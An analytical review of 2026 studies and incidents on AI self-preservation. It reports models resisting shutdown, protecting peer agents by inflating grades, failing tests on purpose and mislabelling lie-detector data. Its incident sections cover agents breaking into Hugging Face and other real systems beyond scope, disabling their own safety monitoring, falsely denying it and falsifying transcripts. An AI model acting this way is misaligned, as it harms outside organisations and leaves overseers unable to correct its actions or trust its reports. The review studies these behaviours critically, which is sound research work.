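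But doubt about who is asking doesn't explain every failure. In the real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had successfully checked the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. It also received a request to stop because its budget was nearly used up, and took this as a reason to work faster.

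In all three collections, failures were rarest when the request said that someone had cancelled the task. This fits the explanation that agents try to survive in order to finish their tasks, since an agent whose task is cancelled would no longer have that reason to resist. But in just over half of the failures on the first collection, the agent gave no reason. Many of these agents may have continued a familiar sequence of steps without thinking about shutdown.

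### Protecting other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) report a finding in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that is harder to explain by a model's need to survive in order to complete its task. They asked a model to grade another AI agent's work, or to manage the files containing that agent's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the model to protect the other agent, but all eight models in the study sometimes did, by inflating grades or interfering with the process.

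Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7 per cent of trials in one scenario when it had previously worked well with the other agent. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research in which scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts stopped emphasising the importance of the goal. Such emphasis can't explain Potter's results, because her team's prompts didn't include it.

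Instrumental self-preservation doesn't predict this behaviour. The grader is in no danger, and it can finish its task even if the other agent is switched off. Protecting the other agent means doing the task badly. A defender could reply that a good partner is useful for later work, and models did protect cooperative partners more. But they also protected uncooperative ones to some extent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, makes the reply less convincing. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The behavior therefore looks more like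 a general reluctance to harm others, which safety training might well produce, than loyalty to other AIs.

That explanation also fits the behavior of Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. But Potter's team also lists role-play, patterns in the training data and a real motive to preserve other models as possible causes. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know which explanation is right.

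Even so, the models may be goal-directed here, with a goal that nobody assigned. Protecting the other agent could give a model a reason to protect itself. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent, on average, when there was another agent. Some of Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the concern that the other agent would lose its partner if Flash were gone. This reasoning has the same structure as the coffee robot's, except that the goal concerns another agent rather than coffee.

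### Swapping roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in models' advice. They showed a model the test scores of a system in use and of a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to replace the system. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate, with the same scores each time. They counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the candidate.

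In 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would do it 25 per cent of the time, but it would show the opposite pattern just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. Models brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they were in the first role, and dismissed the same costs when they were in the second.

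Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, with Qwen3-8B's rate falling from 85.6 per cent to 41.6 per cent. If models protected themselves because they had worked out that survival was useful, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias, or at least not to halve it. The scenarios also gave the models no unfinished task that replacement would interrupt.

Role-play seems a better explanation than self-preservation. A lawyer who argued for one client in the morning and for the opponent in the afternoon would show the same reversal without fearing for her job. The test would separate the two explanations more clearly if a model also had to speak for some other product, with nothing at stake for itself. The bias is a good reason not to let a model decide on its own replacement, but it is weak evidence that the model has survival as a goal.

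### Whose interests the agent protects

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, made such comparisons using agents that act. A simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up computing power or report its mistakes. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report that its checks on drug doses are faulty. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of those cases the human didn't get the outcome they needed.

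This figure is much higher than the 5.1 per cent in *Instrumental Choices* partly because the definition is broader. It covers anything an agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, including objecting before it complies. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the human, which is often sensible. Every scenario also combined at least seven of the eight pressures that the researchers expected to encourage self-preservation.

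The rate for a single model varies just as widely between studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' runs and took the shortcut in 16.7 per cent of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs. In *ShutdownMod*, where it could verify who was asking, it failed to stop in at most about 1 per cent of tests. These rates depend too much on the situation to measure a fixed desire to survive.

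Zhang and colleagues' most informative results come from pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but change who bears the cost:

| Decision | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Label transcripts to train a lie detector** | 21% mislabel more deceptive ones when the detector will monitor the agent | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a person |
| **Take a knowledge test** | 24% fail on purpose when a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
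| **Uninstall itself and delete its memory** | 10% resist when nothing else is lost | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes |
| **Accept a cost cut** | 51% resist when it removes the agent | 64% when it removes an ordinary tool |

The first two pairs suggest that some agents act on what will happen to them, but the last two suggest that much of what looks like self-preservation protects something else. If the researchers had run only the version with the clinic's notes, they might have mistaken concern about patients for a desire to survive.

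The reasons agents gave support the same conclusion. Agents mentioned their own fate in 37 per cent of self-preservation cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, self-preservation cases in which agents mentioned their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all runs, while those in which they mentioned the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases that mentioned the task roughly halved and those that mentioned the agent's own fate did not change. Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, but here the agents' behaviour changed as one would expect from the reasons they gave.

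Telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent in the runs where the researchers tried it, so suspicion of a test doesn't seem to explain much of the behaviour. Imitation is much harder to rule out. An agent that fails a test to avoid deletion may have worked out that it can't achieve its goals once it is gone, or it may be doing what a person in a story would do when a high score meant death. Both agents would respond to the threat in the same way, and both would be goal-directed in the predictive sense. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving the agent a goal that its own deletion would serve and seeing whether it still failed the test.

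## Incidents with working AI agents

In most experiments on self-preservation, researchers tell an agent that someone is about to switch it off, so the agent may be responding partly to the staging. Incidents from companies' own tests and internal work don't have this problem, because nobody set out to threaten the agents' survival. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such incidents in 2026, and the records give some idea of what the agents were pursuing.

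### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's developers didn't intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and many went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

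Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a "highly persistent" research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

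Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how that scorer worked.

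An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it** | 97 |
| **Finding solutions or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Exploring in case something useful turned up** | 44 |
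| **Carrying out an assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Resetting the target program** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and survival isn't among the motives listed. However, Wijk and colleagues could have missed a weak or rare self-preservation motive. They ran twelve searches over roughly 1,300 transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans and helping other agents, but none for self-preservation, and they had no time to check the classification carefully.

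In the break-in, the agents pursued a passing score. They had been told to use only the specified weakness, and they often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is therefore only partly right to take the break-in as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. The behaviour is closer to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. The agents look goal-directed in both the predictive sense and the planning sense, because "It wants to pass" predicts their behaviour well and they weigh the likely results of different actions in their written reasoning. Their interest in infrastructure and credentials also fits the thesis of instrumental convergence, though it concerns resources and not survival.

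The agents didn't use every means available. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But such ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did, and over 90 per cent of those already established on the board joined the attack.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

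Some of the agents' experiments on the scoring system were likely to crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task. Other agents recruited volunteers to run these experiments, usually ones with little of their computing budget left. One recruit still had a very large budget and hesitated because ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. It agreed under pressure from the others, reasoning that the sacrifice was rational with its "own utility maybe already near zero". Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. It wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead.

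This is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive for its own sake, and fits the coffee robot argument much better. Both agents thought they had probably ruined their chances already, because they had seen their flags in a way that the imagined scorer would punish. So staying on would do little for their tasks. An agent that still hoped to pass was more careful. It had been the first to propose leaving behind a script that would report on the scorer after the agent's run ended, but it deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

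The agents also seem to have cared somewhat about each other's success. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this.

The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the work could continue without the first agent. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. An outside process probably ended their runs. There is no sign that the agents knew the shutdown was coming, so it is weak evidence about whether they would have resisted.

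### Reckless pursuit of a task

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents, comprising seven runs. In each run, a Claude model working alone had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

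In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious software in a public repository and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to publish, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

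The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in the results of only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from various points with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unmistakable statement that the model had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays.

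The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in replays that suggested nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model convinced itself that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, but it carried on in most replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

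Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. Survival for its own sake would have been such a goal, so this finding comes closer to ruling it out than those of the other investigations. An agent whose main goal was to keep running also seems unlikely to try to abort its task.

Some of what looks like devotion to a goal may be what Anthropic calls a momentum effect. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since. The model was flexible in its methods but rigid about whether to proceed, which resembles what psychologists call habit. An agent with enough momentum might also ignore a request to shut down, even if it placed no value on staying on.

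### Weakened monitoring

OpenAI reported two further cases in October 2026, both from internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent repairing software on October 3 switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards before deciding that routine instructions allowed them to be weakened.

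OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

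Self-preservation is a more plausible explanation for these cases than for the others, because an agent that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to remove a monitor. But ABC News reports no finding of that motive, and the instructions could explain the behavior without it. The false denial looks suspicious, but an agent that had lost track of its own changes might also have made it. OpenAI could test for evasion by giving agents an equally good excuse to remove either a monitor or a harmless component, such as a usage counter. If they removed the monitor more often, that would be evidence of evasion.

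### Reading motives from records

All these incidents came to light because something went wrong, and most happened in hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four, which suggests that such break-ins are rare. But the scan checked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that protected itself inside its own system.

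The incidents also had no control group. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that when Anthropic first disclosed three of them, it warned that they were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. Anthropic's replays partly make up for this, because they change one thing and hold the rest of the record fixed. No one has published a similar test of the Hugging Face agents in which some have tasks they can complete or receive notice of a shutdown.

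The companies also hold the records. Wijk and colleagues could cover only the questions and dates agreed with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their findings. The agreement did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Anthropic investigated its own models, though METR has agreed to examine the same incidents independently.

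A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives, even when the record is complete. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that nobody overseeing it would read them, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. If models change what they write about harm depending on who they think will read it, they might do the same when writing about their own survival.

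### Harm without self-preservation

Even so, there is strong evidence that agents can do serious damage in pursuit of a task, even without any desire to survive. An argument for existential risk could therefore leave out the second premise and rest on the claims that capable agents will sometimes pursue tasks by means that nobody authorised, and that sufficiently capable ones could cause a catastrophe that way.

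The incidents support the first half of this argument well. They also fit the reply to Grace that very hard objectives push systems towards dangerous methods, since most of the agents that started the cheating at OpenAI had impossible tasks. But an agent can report that it is stuck instead of using such methods, as GPT-5.5 did in *Instrumental Choices*.

The second half of the argument needs much more evidence than these incidents provide. The agents were pursuing a flag or a passing score, and nothing suggests that they would have had any use for power after getting it. A catastrophe would require a task for which catastrophic means were useful, or an accident on a vast scale. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. The attack seems to be a better warning about agents that disregard limits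 than about agents that want to survive.

How worrying this is depends partly on whether developers can correct the behaviour. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company turned the failures into new tests and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that repeatedly patching the latest symptom without finding the underlying problem is like sitting on a time bomb. Anthropic's results are mildly encouraging. In a simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But 30 per cent is still a lot, and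 the newer models always said first, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

People also have a better chance of stopping an agent that lacks self-preservation once they notice what it is doing. The damage would have to happen before they intervened or continue afterwards. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, two days after the main attack began, which is quick enough to contain a data breach but might be too slow for something worse. A project could also continue after an agent stopped, as agents that were willing to end their own runs left notes and tools for others on the message board.
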